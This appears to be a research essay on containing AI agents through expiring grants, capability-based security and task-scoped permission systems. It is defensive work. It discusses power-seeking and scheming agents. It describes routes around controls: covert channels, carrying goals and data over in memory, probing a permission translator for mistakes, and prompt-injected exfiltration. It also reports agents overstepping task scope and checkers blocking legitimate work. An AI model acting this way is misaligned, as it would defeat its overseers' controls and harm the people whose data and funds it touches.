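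Developers can try to get a similar effect by training agents over short horizons. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents this as more promising than weaker optimisation. In myopic training, the developer updates the model based only on what happens before a set time, so training doesn't reward elaborate long-term plans. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training, combined with an overseer's feedback on each step, prevented language model agents from learning multi-step tricks for earning reward without doing the intended work.

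It is unclear how often ordinary training produces agents with such short-sighted goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith treats goals that extend beyond the current training episode as a prerequisite for scheming, in which a model plays along with its training to gain power later. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* tentatively gives a near-future model that wants reward for its own sake a 55% chance of caring only about the current episode and a 45% chance of caring about reward across episodes, perhaps including reward for other copies of itself. These are one researcher's guesses, but they imply a substantial chance that there will be agents in which an expiring grant could weaken the motive to seek power.

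An agent's goals may also change after training. The same post suggests that notes could help turn a model with goals limited to one episode into one with goals that span many. A memory file might therefore carry goals as well as information from one task to the next.

### Carry-over as a motive

A short grant also helps because acquiring power takes time. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might be useful, but the agent may not have time to break into other machines and use them. This protection weakens as agents get faster, and it assumes that the agent doesn't care what happens after the ten minutes.

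If an agent does care, expiry gives it a reason to seek things that don't expire, such as copied data, money or a new account. It can also try to convince the accountant that the next reconciliation requires wider access. In the table, copied data worth 0.02 on each later task makes taking the credential worthwhile again. With the original odds of detection, anything above 0.001 per task is enough. What the agent keeps can also link grants that look harmless separately.

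A narrow grant closes some of these routes. An agent can't open an account with read-only access, and a harness that erases the agent's memory can prevent it from keeping a private copy of what it read. But the agent has to give the accountant an answer, and the accountant will remember it. A company can't eliminate the influence the agent has through its answers without making it useless.

Expiry removes an agent's motive to take a permission now for later use, provided the agent has lasting goals, believes the permission will end and can't get the same benefit in another form. The agent may still have a reason to seek more access for the current task, depending on whether the grant is sufficient and how hard it is trying to succeed. It also still has a reason to acquire data, money or influence that will outlast the permission.

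## What does capability-based security guarantee?

An agent with an expiring grant still has some reasons to want more access, so any limit on its power has to hold even if the agent works against that limit. Capability-based security is an approach to designing operating systems and programming languages that aims to provide such limits. Its main guarantee is that a program can gain access to something only through a program that already has access to it. If the underlying system enforces its rules, this holds however the program behaves. But the guarantee is narrower than it may seem, and some of its gaps matter more as agents become more capable.

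### From capability lists to the confused deputy

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that would run many people's programs at once. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 history of capability-based systems, describes the design. Each program had a list of capabilities. Each capability named an object, such as a section of memory, and specified what the program could do with it, such as read it but not change it. The program could use only the objects named on its list.

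A program could also start a subordinate program, which began with an empty capability list. The parent could copy capabilities from its own list to the subordinate's, optionally with reduced rights, and remove them later. It could not give the subordinate anything it lacked itself. This helped with debugging, because someone testing a faulty program could keep it away from the rest of their files. A task-scoped grant is similar, in that an agent that starts a helper to check one column of a ledger could give it access to that column and nothing else. Passing on a weaker right but never a stronger one is called attenuation, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes it a basic rule for delegation between AI agents.

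MIT built the first working system of this kind on a PDP-1, an early minicomputer, and students used it until the mid-1970s. A group at the University of Chicago tried to build capabilities into hardware. They never finished the machine, but its design influenced later ones. The design kept capabilities separate from ordinary data so that a program could not forge one by writing it as data.

Mainstream operating systems instead attach an access control list to each file, which records who may do what with it, and a program generally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about what can go wrong with such permissions, set in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

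Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they named. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics in a file called STAT, which was in the compiler's own directory, so it allowed the compiler to write to any file there. The same directory contained BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to put the debugging output in BILL. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to BILL. It was, so the output replaced the billing records.

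The compiler's code for writing output was correct when programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for another purpose. Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers sometimes had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added one. Tymshare eventually let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two options.

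Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. In a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would have supplied a capability for the output file. A customer without access to BILL could not have supplied a capability for it.

The compiler's access to BILL is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a building where the doors open by themselves for anyone entitled to enter, so nobody has to choose a key. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction for programmers, attributes five to eight of the entries on a well-known list of the top ten web security risks to confused deputies like the compiler. For AI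 agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends replacing ambient credentials with task-scoped capabilities.

An agent reconciling ledgers can also become a confused deputy, because it follows the accountant's instructions but reads text that other people wrote, such as the planted request for the account history in Silverlock's example. Capabilities help here, but less than they would have helped Tymshare. Mentioning the account history in a memo doesn't give the agent a capability for it. But if the agent already has one, it may match the memo's words to that capability and use it, so its judgement still matters for everything it can already access. Miller and colleagues warn of a similar problem with a program that tries every key it has until one works. They conclude that eliminating ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee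 it.

### How naming a file can widen access

The access a program needs can depend on something as small as how its user names a file. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two commands in the Unix operating system that both copy the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first command, the shell (the program that reads these commands) passes cp two pieces of text, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt", and cp has to open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any file name, cp needs access to every file the user can open. Even the strictest application of least privilege can't reduce that access as long as cp receives names.

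In the second command, the shell opens the two files marked by < and > and gives cat direct connections to them. Ordinary Unix systems still run cat with all the user's permissions, but it needs only those two connections to do this job.

Habitat Chronicles applies the same idea to Microsoft Word. When someone picks a document from the "open file" window, the operating system usually gives Word the document's name, and Word uses the name to open it. The operating system could instead open the document and give Word access to that file alone. The user would pick the document as they do now, with no extra security questions.

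Like a user running the cp command, an accountant who tells an agent to "reconcile the March ledgers" identifies the files without passing access to them, so the agent may have to search the whole finance folder. If the accountant selects the two files and the system passes them to the agent, the agent needs access only to those files. This works well when the accountant knows which files the job requires. But people often give an agent a task partly so that it can find out what is relevant, and then nobody can select the right files in advance.

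### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is a direct right, from authority, which includes indirect effects. In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, a file that lists a Unix system's user accounts, and a program called Bob does not. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it without having permission.

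Bob's authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to communicate with Bob, and her willingness to pass the text on. A complete list of permissions would include the first two but not the third. Finding out what Bob can do therefore requires knowing how Alice behaves as well as what she can access.

An intermediary can also narrow authority. Habitat Chronicles gives the example of the Unix command for changing a password. Ordinary users don't have permission to edit the password file, but they can run this command, which has that permission. The command also has permission to delete the file, but its programmers gave users no way to make it do that. Users therefore have authority to change their own passwords but not to delete everyone else's.

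Miller and Shapiro point out that Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority. Suppose the accountant's agent has permission to read two ledgers and to message a payroll assistant that answers any question about salaries. The agent has few permissions, but through the assistant it has authority to read much of the payroll. Noyan's experiment measured permissions, so authority could have fallen by more or less than permissions did.

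### What a program can ever reach

The modern version of the theory treats everything in a computer system as an object, meaning a piece of code together with its own private data. A file, a running program and an AI agent can all be objects. The object-capability model, which Miller and Shapiro set out, has three main rules:

1. A reference both identifies an object and carries the right to use it, and no program can forge one.
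2. An object can affect the world outside itself only by sending messages to objects for which it holds references.
3. A message can include references, which the recipient can then use.

Many programming languages let programs break these rules. In C++, for example, a program can turn a number into a reference to a location in memory, so it can forge access to something nobody gave it.

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, works through every way in which an object called Bob could come to hold a reference to another called Carol:

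- Bob may have had the reference when the system started.
- Bob may have created Carol.
- Bob's creator may have had a reference to Carol and included it when creating Bob.
- Another object with references to both Bob and Carol may have sent Bob the reference to Carol.

These are the only four ways Bob can get access to an object. Creating a new object doesn't give him access to anything that already existed, and the last two ways require somebody else to have access first. Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

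A map of a capability system, with a point for each object and an arrow for each reference, shows a limit on what any object could ever obtain. Suppose the map contains two groups of objects with no arrows between them. Only an object with references to both groups could create the first arrow between them. No object has both, and any new object gets its references from its creator, so the groups will stay separate forever. Within the rules of the model, an agent in one group can't get into the other, however clever or persistent it is.

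When a path does exist, the map can't settle the matter. Miller distinguishes three sets of effects that a program might be able to cause:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA is the program's eventual authority, meaning what it will be able to do. Nobody can calculate this in general, because it depends on how every relevant program behaves. TA is the limit you get from the map alone, by assuming that any object might do anything its references allow. It is easy to calculate, but it includes many things that will never happen. BA is a tighter limit that also uses the known behaviour of some objects. EA lies within BA, which lies within TA (EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA), so the program will never be able to do anything outside either limit, though it may not be able to do everything inside both.

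Here is how this applies to the agent with access to two ledgers, assuming that it can send messages to the accountant:

| Could the agent ever... | Answer from the map alone | What could turn "maybe" into "no" |
|---|---|---|
| read a file that has no connection to anything the agent can reach? | No | |
| change a ledger, if it has only a read-only version? | Maybe | Checking the code that makes the version read-only |
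| see the payroll, if the accountant can open it? | Maybe | Knowing that the accountant won't share it |

The second row may be surprising. In this model, a read-only version of a ledger is a separate object that has full access to the ledger but responds only to read requests. Someone looking only at the map can't rule out that this object will pass on its full access. Such an object can be very simple, so a programmer can usually check its code and change the answer to "no", but nobody can check the accountant this way.

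The guarantee covers the future as well as the present, so it is relevant to whether an agent can accumulate power over many tasks. If the agent has no path to the payroll on its first night, it won't have one on its 365th unless some object connects them. But a system that issues task-scoped grants contains a service that makes such connections. If this service can grant access to anything in the company, the existing connections alone can't rule out the agent gaining access to any of it. Any useful limit then depends on the rules the service follows and the people who can change them.

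Miller originally defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of both, and of the limits on them, using a small model programming language.

### Taking access back

In the object-capability model, nobody can remove a reference from the object that holds it. This seems to rule out temporary grants, but there is a way around it that David Redell described in 1974. Suppose Alice is the accountant's program, Bob is the agent and Carol is a ledger. Alice wants to let Bob use Carol for an hour:

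1. Alice creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a revoker. Only the revoker has a reference to Carol.
2. Alice gives Bob a reference to the forwarder and keeps the reference to the revoker.
3. Bob sends messages to the forwarder, which passes them through the revoker to Carol. Bob can use the forwarder as if it were Carol.
4. After an hour, Alice tells the revoker to stop. It deletes its reference to Carol, and Bob's messages no longer reach the ledger.

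Bob still has the reference to the forwarder, but it is now useless. If Bob gave a copy to a helper called Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment, because Bob could only share the forwarder. This is valuable for AI agents that delegate work to other agents, since Alice doesn't need to know who has copies. Programmers can build other limits in the same way. Habitat Chronicles suggests a capability that works only once and has an expiry date.

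The simple version fails if Carol replies to one of Bob's messages with a direct reference to herself, because Bob can then bypass the forwarder. A more elaborate version, called a membrane, prevents this by putting a forwarder in front of every reference that passes between Bob and Carol in either direction. Alice can then disable all the forwarders at once.

However, a membrane lets ordinary data through without a forwarder, because revoking access to data already received would achieve nothing. In his code, Miller calls such data "irrevocable knowledge", which is one form of carry-over. An agent whose task is to read may get most of a grant's value long before the grant expires.

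Revocation is also less reliable across a network. If the revoker runs on another company's machine, a broken connection could stop Alice's instruction from arriving, and Bob would keep the access. Miller's remedy is for the revoker to cut off access automatically when it has been out of contact with Alice for too long. That delay limits how long Bob can keep access after Alice tries to withdraw it. An expiry time set in advance would also avoid the problem, because it doesn't depend on a later message getting through.

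Forwarders also make audits harder. A security officer who asks which programs may use Carol will get a list that includes the revoker but not Bob or Ted. Alice followed good practice by restricting Bob, but this made the official list misleading. Habitat Chronicles concedes that nobody can know for certain who has access in a capability system, but argues that access control lists only appear to do better. People share passwords, and the list doesn't show when an assistant is using the boss's account. A forwarder can at least record whom Alice gave it to and log each use.

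### Confinement

Revocation stops a program from using a resource, but the program may already have sent information from it elsewhere. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use somebody else's program without it leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. He pointed out that leaks are particularly hard to deal with because they usually leave no evidence, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers can use them to support a complaint.

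Miller and Shapiro explain their solution with an old-fashioned pocket calculator. You might not trust its manufacturer to get the sums right, but you could enter your financial data without worrying about leaks, because you could see that the calculator had no wires coming out of it. In a capability system, references take the place of wires. The manufacturer supplies the calculator's code in a standard package that contains no references to anything outside itself. The customer checks that it is a genuine package of this kind, then starts the calculator with only the references she chooses to provide. If she starts two calculators, they can't communicate with each other unless she connects them.

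Cassie doesn't need to read or understand Max's code. This matters for AI agents because nobody can work out everything a large language model will do by reading its code and parameters. But Cassie has to start the program herself, on a system she trusts. If Max offers the calculator as a website, she can't see what else it has access to. A company that sends its ledgers to an AI model on the developer's servers is in the same position. It can limit the agent's access to the company's own systems, but it has to trust the developer about what happens on those servers.

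### Three myths about capabilities

By 2003, many researchers believed that capability systems offered nothing new or couldn't provide the protections described above. Miller, Yee and Shapiro responded to three common misconceptions.

The first was that capabilities and access control lists are equivalent. Both appear to record the same table, with a row for each program or user and a column for each file. An access control list stores a column with its file, while a capability list stores a row with its program. Miller and colleagues replied that the table shows only who has access at one moment, and the two systems differ in how access changes. An access control list has to name everyone who might use the file. These lists are hard to keep up to date when programs constantly start and stop, so in practice they name user accounts, and all of a user's programs get the same access. Capability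 systems can treat each running copy of a program separately and let that copy give some of its own rights to a new program. An AI agent could therefore be given only the access it needs for tonight's reconciliation, rather than all of the finance department's access.

The second myth was that capability systems can't confine programs. In 1984, Earl Boebert made an influential argument for this using a hypothetical system with two levels of secrecy. Programs at the high level may read low-level memory but must not write to it, because they could leak secrets that way. A low-level program stores a copy of its capability to write to low-level memory in that same memory. A high-level program reads the copy and can then write secrets where low-level programs will find them.

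Boebert's attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems, including the Chicago machine, keep data and capabilities separate, so the high-level program could read data in low-level memory without obtaining capabilities from it. Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a formal proof in 2000 that systems with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce confinement.

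The third myth was that nobody can revoke a capability. A capability itself cannot be taken back, but Alice can use a forwarder to make it useless, which achieves the same purpose.

Miller and colleagues thought the myths about confinement and revocation came from comparing capabilities to physical keys that people can copy and give to anyone. Both claims would be true of such keys. But in an object-capability system, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice can already communicate with Bob.

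The comparison with keys still fits many credentials on the internet. A password or an access token is a string of characters, so anyone who can send text can send the credential. Miller conceded in his 2006 thesis that it is impossible to build a channel between machines that don't trust each other that carries data but can't carry permissions. An agent that sees a password could therefore put it in an email or save it in a memory file for its next task. This is a strong argument for keeping keys away from the model, as Silverlock's design does.

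### What a more capable agent could still do

All these guarantees depend on the underlying system enforcing the rules. Miller calls that system a "central point of failure", since a flaw in it could expose everything that runs on it. An agent that is better at finding software flaws therefore threatens the guarantees more, even if its permissions stay the same. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the trusted part of the system small and checking it carefully. The operating system seL4, for example, uses capabilities and has a formal proof that its code does what its specification requires.

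Miller and Shapiro also considered only overt channels, the ways of communicating that a system's rules officially provide. Lampson had already shown that a program can leak data in many other ways. In his simpler examples, the program saves data in a file that its owner can read, or remembers the data until its owner next uses the program. He concluded that a confined program must not keep any memory between uses, a condition that an agent with a memory file does not meet.

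Other leaks are harder to spot. If the program's owner receives a copy of the bill for each job, the program can encode information in the amount. If the system stops two programs from opening the same file at once, one program can open and close a file in a pattern, and another can read the pattern by trying to open it. A program could alternate between heavy calculation and reading from disk, while another program measures how the computer speeds up and slows down. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for channels that nobody intended for communication.

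He proposed making the system control everything a program could use to signal in this way, for instance by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. But he doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he expected the controls to make the system much less efficient. In a 1975 response, Steven Lipner was more pessimistic about the loss of efficiency. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that designers could close the more ordinary channels with little effect on efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow the system down unreasonably.

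Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A short grant then limits the total leaked, which protects large records better than short secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can leak one bit per second. In an hour it could leak 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes, which is a tiny part of most ledgers. But a typical secret cryptographic key is 256 bits long, so the agent could leak one in under five minutes. The agent would also need a program outside the confined area that could receive and decode the message.

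The last gap is that a program can obtain data without any communication. In the object-capability model, a program needs a reference to use a file or another program, but not to use a number. Miller and Shapiro describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A private key is a very large number, so any program that can work it out has it, and the key is safe only because working it out is so difficult.

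An agent can also infer information that it has no permission to read. Suppose one of its ledgers shows that the company paid $84,000 in wages in March and $77,000 in April. If the agent also knows that one employee left at the end of March and nothing else changed, it can work out, without access to the payroll, that this person earned $7,000 a month. A simple program that compares the agent's two ledgers line by line with the same permissions would not learn anyone's salary. A more capable agent can draw more of these inferences from the same files, and it can keep doing so after its access expires if it remembers what it read.

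## How can a system work out which permissions a task needs?

People describe tasks in ordinary language, so before an agent can receive a task-scoped grant, a system has to translate the description into permissions for particular files, tools and actions. If an accountant tells an agent to "reconcile the March ledgers", the system has to work out which files she means, and whether the job includes correcting an entry or emailing a supplier about it. The system can over-grant, giving the agent permissions the task doesn't need, or under-grant, withholding some that the task requires.

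Requests often leave out information the system needs to work out which permissions a task requires. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) on software maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asked for the deletion of old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. An agent proposed deleting another user's files, which broke a rule that was in the benchmark's answer key but not in the request. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions in total, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agents' tools had returned, so the agents could not have found those rules by reading more carefully.

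Even a complete request doesn't settle the matter, because the permissions depend on how the agent does the job. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, imagine an assistant preparing a report. It could process a set of approved records locally, or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. If both plans produce a good report, the task doesn't require access to the larger dataset, even though the second plan can't work without it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the system to look for a plan π that fits the access the agent already has:

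π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions a plan requires, and G is the set the agent currently holds. If no plan fits within G, the system can propose a wider grant or a more modest result. An agent may have to explore before it knows which plans exist, so Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting it limited access to do so.

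Records of what agents use don't reliably show what they need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out that a successful run shows which files an agent opened but not which of them were necessary. Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than the job requires, as *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) documents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time in 544 scenarios. A system that learned from such records which permissions to grant would therefore grant too many.

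### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed a design that grants a permission only if it passes three filters:

1. The role of the agent's department allows it.
2. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, predicts from the task description that the task needs it.
3. It does not complete a combination of permissions that company policy forbids.

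The agent plays no part in making the prediction. In Noyan's example, an engineering department's agent has to summarise a page in Confluence, the company's internal knowledge base. It gets permission only to read Confluence, although its role allows twelve other tools.

To test the design, Noyan had a language model write 600 tasks for the fictional company without seeing the list of fifteen permissions. A separate run then labelled each task with the minimum permissions it required. Noyan separated the steps so that the wording of the tasks would not give away the labels. The labels closely matched an expert review of 60 tasks.

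Noyan then trained a classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier gives each permission a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if its confidence is above a cutoff. In the recommended setting, the cutoff is 0.8 for high-risk permissions such as reading the database, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for low-risk ones. Raising the cutoffs reduces over-grants but produces more under-grants. The table below compares RoBERTa-large, a small model that a company can run on its own computers, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that Noyan gave six worked examples. The last column adds up the unneeded permissions in an average grant, counting 3 for a high-risk permission, 2 for a medium-risk one and 1 for a low-risk one.

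| Classifier | Cutoffs (high / medium / low risk) | Tasks missing a needed permission | Weight of unneeded permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 for all | 22% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 11% | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 10% | 2.88 |

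Noyan argues that a security gate should err on the side of granting too few permissions, because a missing permission may stop a task but gives an attacker nothing to use. That is reasonable if the danger comes from outside, but if the agent itself might seek power, granting too few permissions also gives it more reason to take extra access.

Before running the experiments, Noyan committed to a standard for real deployment that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a permission they needed and precision to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged across the fifteen permissions. No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting reached a precision of 0.915, but 21% of tasks lacked a needed permission. Claude Haiku's loosest setting reduced that to 10%, but its precision was only 0.697. The closest attempt used a fixed list to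 decide who could email people outside the company and left everything else to the classifier. Precision rose to 0.940, but 18% of tasks still lacked a needed permission.

The headline result, an 84.4% cut in risk-weighted exposure compared with 27.9% for roles alone, is more flattering. But the score also rises when needed permissions are removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier alone scored 84.2%. Adding the role ceiling raised this to 84.4% only because the ceiling removed a needed permission from each of two tasks, which made the system less useful.

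The access the agents kept is a better sign. Under the full system, average exposure was 4.85, compared with 31 for an agent with all fifteen permissions. Unneeded permissions accounted for only 0.53 of the 4.85, so roughly nine-tenths of the remaining exposure came from permissions the agents needed.

A more sophisticated classifier might not do much better. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the unneeded risk that remained, which Noyan attributes to the permission being too coarse: it covers both sensitive and harmless data. Splitting it in two would let the system grant access to the harmless data alone. The under-grants have no similarly simple fix, because they were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions.

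Results from other systems suggest that the difficulty depends heavily on how much preparation people have done. *ceLLMate* (2025) had models choose from ready-made policies for agents that use a web browser, and leading models picked the right set for more than 94% of tasks. *ActGov* (2026) had a model write the policies using sample tasks. The agent scored 0.100 for useful work under a policy written for a different collection of tasks, compared with 0.600 under a policy written for the tasks it was doing and 0.767 with no protection. No attacks succeeded under the mismatched policy, so a security test that counted only successful attacks would not have shown this drop.

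Changing a cutoff trades over-grants for under-grants, or the reverse, but a system that is better at identifying what a task requires can reduce both. *From Procedures to Permissions* examined a model that divides work among helper agents and decides which tools and files each one gets. The researchers trained the model on examples in which written procedures specified what each step required. The precision of its file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 45.0% to 56.6%.

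### Rules against dangerous combinations

Noyan's third filter addresses permissions that are acceptable separately but dangerous together. Its main target is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three may follow instructions planted in the untrusted content and send the private data to an attacker.

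Noyan wrote three rules for the fictional company. An agent that can read the database may not make web requests, except in the data and analytics department. An agent that can read the database may not email outsiders, except in four departments whose work requires it. An agent that can read uploaded files may not make web requests in any department. Because these rules come from company policy, nobody can change their effect by rewording a task.

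With the recommended classifier in place, the rules never removed anything, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested what would happen if an attacker got past the classifier, leaving only the role ceilings and the rules. In three departments, the rules reduced the ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6% but also blocked legitimate tasks: 6% in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics. The rules had no effect on the other three departments, whose ceilings contained no forbidden pairs.

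The rules blocked so much work because a role ceiling lists what a department may do over a year. Every department can read uploaded files, so the rule about uploads removed web access from every data and analytics task. This blocked 28 of the department's 90 tasks, none of which involved an uploaded file. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair.

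Noyan concludes that rules against using two permissions together should apply while the agent works. The agent could then use either permission, and the system would block the other only when the agent tried to use it. This should prevent nearly all of the wrongful blocks, but Noyan has not tested it.

### Authorising the operation as well as the tool

Noyan's permissions apply to whole tools, so an agent with permission to email outsiders can send anything to anyone. Most web services issue general permissions that have the same limitation. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password.

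Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, designed PAuth to authorise exactly the operations that a task implies. They argue that adding finer permissions to OAuth wouldn't work, because many details are unknown until the task is under way. In their main example, a user tells an agent to check the balance owed on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. PAuth handles this as follows:

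1. The user signs the text of the task electronically, so the agent can't alter it, and the text goes to both Citi and Chase.
2. On each company's server, a language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the conditions for each operation. Chase's version allows a payment to the Citi account if the balance is over $1,000 and the amount is a quarter of the balance.
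3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the figure and how Citi produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, the condition, the sum and the recipient, and makes the payment.

If the agent asks for $301 instead, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to go ahead. The agent can't forge Citi's figure because it doesn't have Citi's signing key. If the language model fails to produce a valid program, the server asks the user before authorising anything.

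Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, a set of tests for agent security. They also created 634 unauthorised calls that changed details such as amounts and recipients, used tools the task didn't involve, or skipped conditions. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without a question to the user when their descriptions were complete, but only 71 did with the original descriptions.

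The other 29 show that the difficulty moved into the wording of the task. One original task said only to "check and update" the next month's rent payment, and the researchers added that the payment should be $1,200. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, and OAuth would indeed grant too much even for a perfectly clear task. But unclear tasks are much of the problem for somebody trying to limit an agent in an office. When a description leaves something out, PAuth at least prompts a question, whereas Noyan's classifier fills the gap with a guess.

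PAuth also relies on the language model translating the task correctly, which four models did on every task they were given. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would rarely cause harm, because the resulting rule would have to match an unauthorised call by coincidence. This argument is convincing for an agent that goes wrong at random. But they also note that an agent can run the same kind of translation itself to see which details will trigger a question. A hostile agent could use this to search for mistakes and then make a call that fits one. The 634 test calls did not include that kind of search.

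### Checking each call

Another approach lets the agent keep its tools and decides whether to allow each use when the agent attempts it. Surapani and colleagues favour this in their review, arguing that this is when the system has to consider identity, intent and policy together.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three widely available software kits for building agents, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular values it supplies, such as an account number. In a demonstration with LangChain and a simulated merchant, an agent redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the software carried out the change because the account number was in the correct format.

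Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares every call with rules written by the operator, the organisation running the agent. It checks that the tool is on the approved list, that restricted values such as account numbers are also approved, and that any payment is under a ceiling. Calls that could do harm if repeated also need an identifier to prevent duplicates. ScopeGate blocks any call that fails a check or causes an error. It stopped all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls by a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. While building it, Mellafe Zuvic found that an earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the check for amounts over the ceiling didn't catch.

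ScopeGate does not work out which permissions a task needs; it applies the same rules whether the accountant has asked for a payment or a summary. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to spend $499 when its user asked it to pay $100.

Some companies instead have a language model judge each call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who are constantly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code's "auto mode" sends each call to a classifier rather than to the user, and Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans.

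Yang and colleagues measured how well such checkers work when the request is vague. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's apparent improvement came only from the stronger model refusing to judge the difficult cases, because the software treated each refusal as a block.

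Adding one sentence to the request made a much larger difference. For the deletion task, the sentence specified whose files the agent could delete, and in which project and environment. On the same actions, the checkers then approved between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope ones and wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of the legitimate ones. The sentences came from the answer key, so the results apply to a user who states every rule. They suggest that the missing rules were a bigger obstacle than the checkers' judgement.

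Suppose an accountant asks an agent to pay a $100 invoice from a particular supplier. The designs would limit the agent in different ways:

| Design | Source of the limits | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's filters | The role, a prediction from the task and company policy | Use the payment tool for any amount and recipient |
| PAuth | A translation of the task the accountant signed | Pay that supplier $100 |
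| ScopeGate | Rules the company wrote beforehand | Pay any approved supplier up to the ceiling |
| A model that judges each call | The model's reading of the request | Make any payment the model thinks the request covers |

A company could combine them. For instance, if the agent's task is only to reconcile ledgers, Noyan's filters would withhold the payment tool, so no later check would have to catch a bad payment made with it.

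### Does the protection hold however capable the agent becomes?

Noyan argues that the protection will last as agents improve, partly because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. The classifier also doesn't have to improve along with the agent, because it judges the user's request instead of the agent's behaviour. Noyan's small model took about fourteen minutes to train and did about as well overall as Claude Haiku.

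The claim is right about the credential itself, provided that the enforcement works. But a company usually withholds a credential to prevent some effect, and an agent may be able to cause that effect in other ways. An agent that can't make web requests through the usual tool might still be able to run code that makes them, or put the same data in an email. A more capable agent is more likely to find these alternatives. Noyan's first paper makes a more cautious claim, that removing web access takes away the "most straightforward" way to send data out.

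Zhou and Zhang give a condition that would close these routes:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

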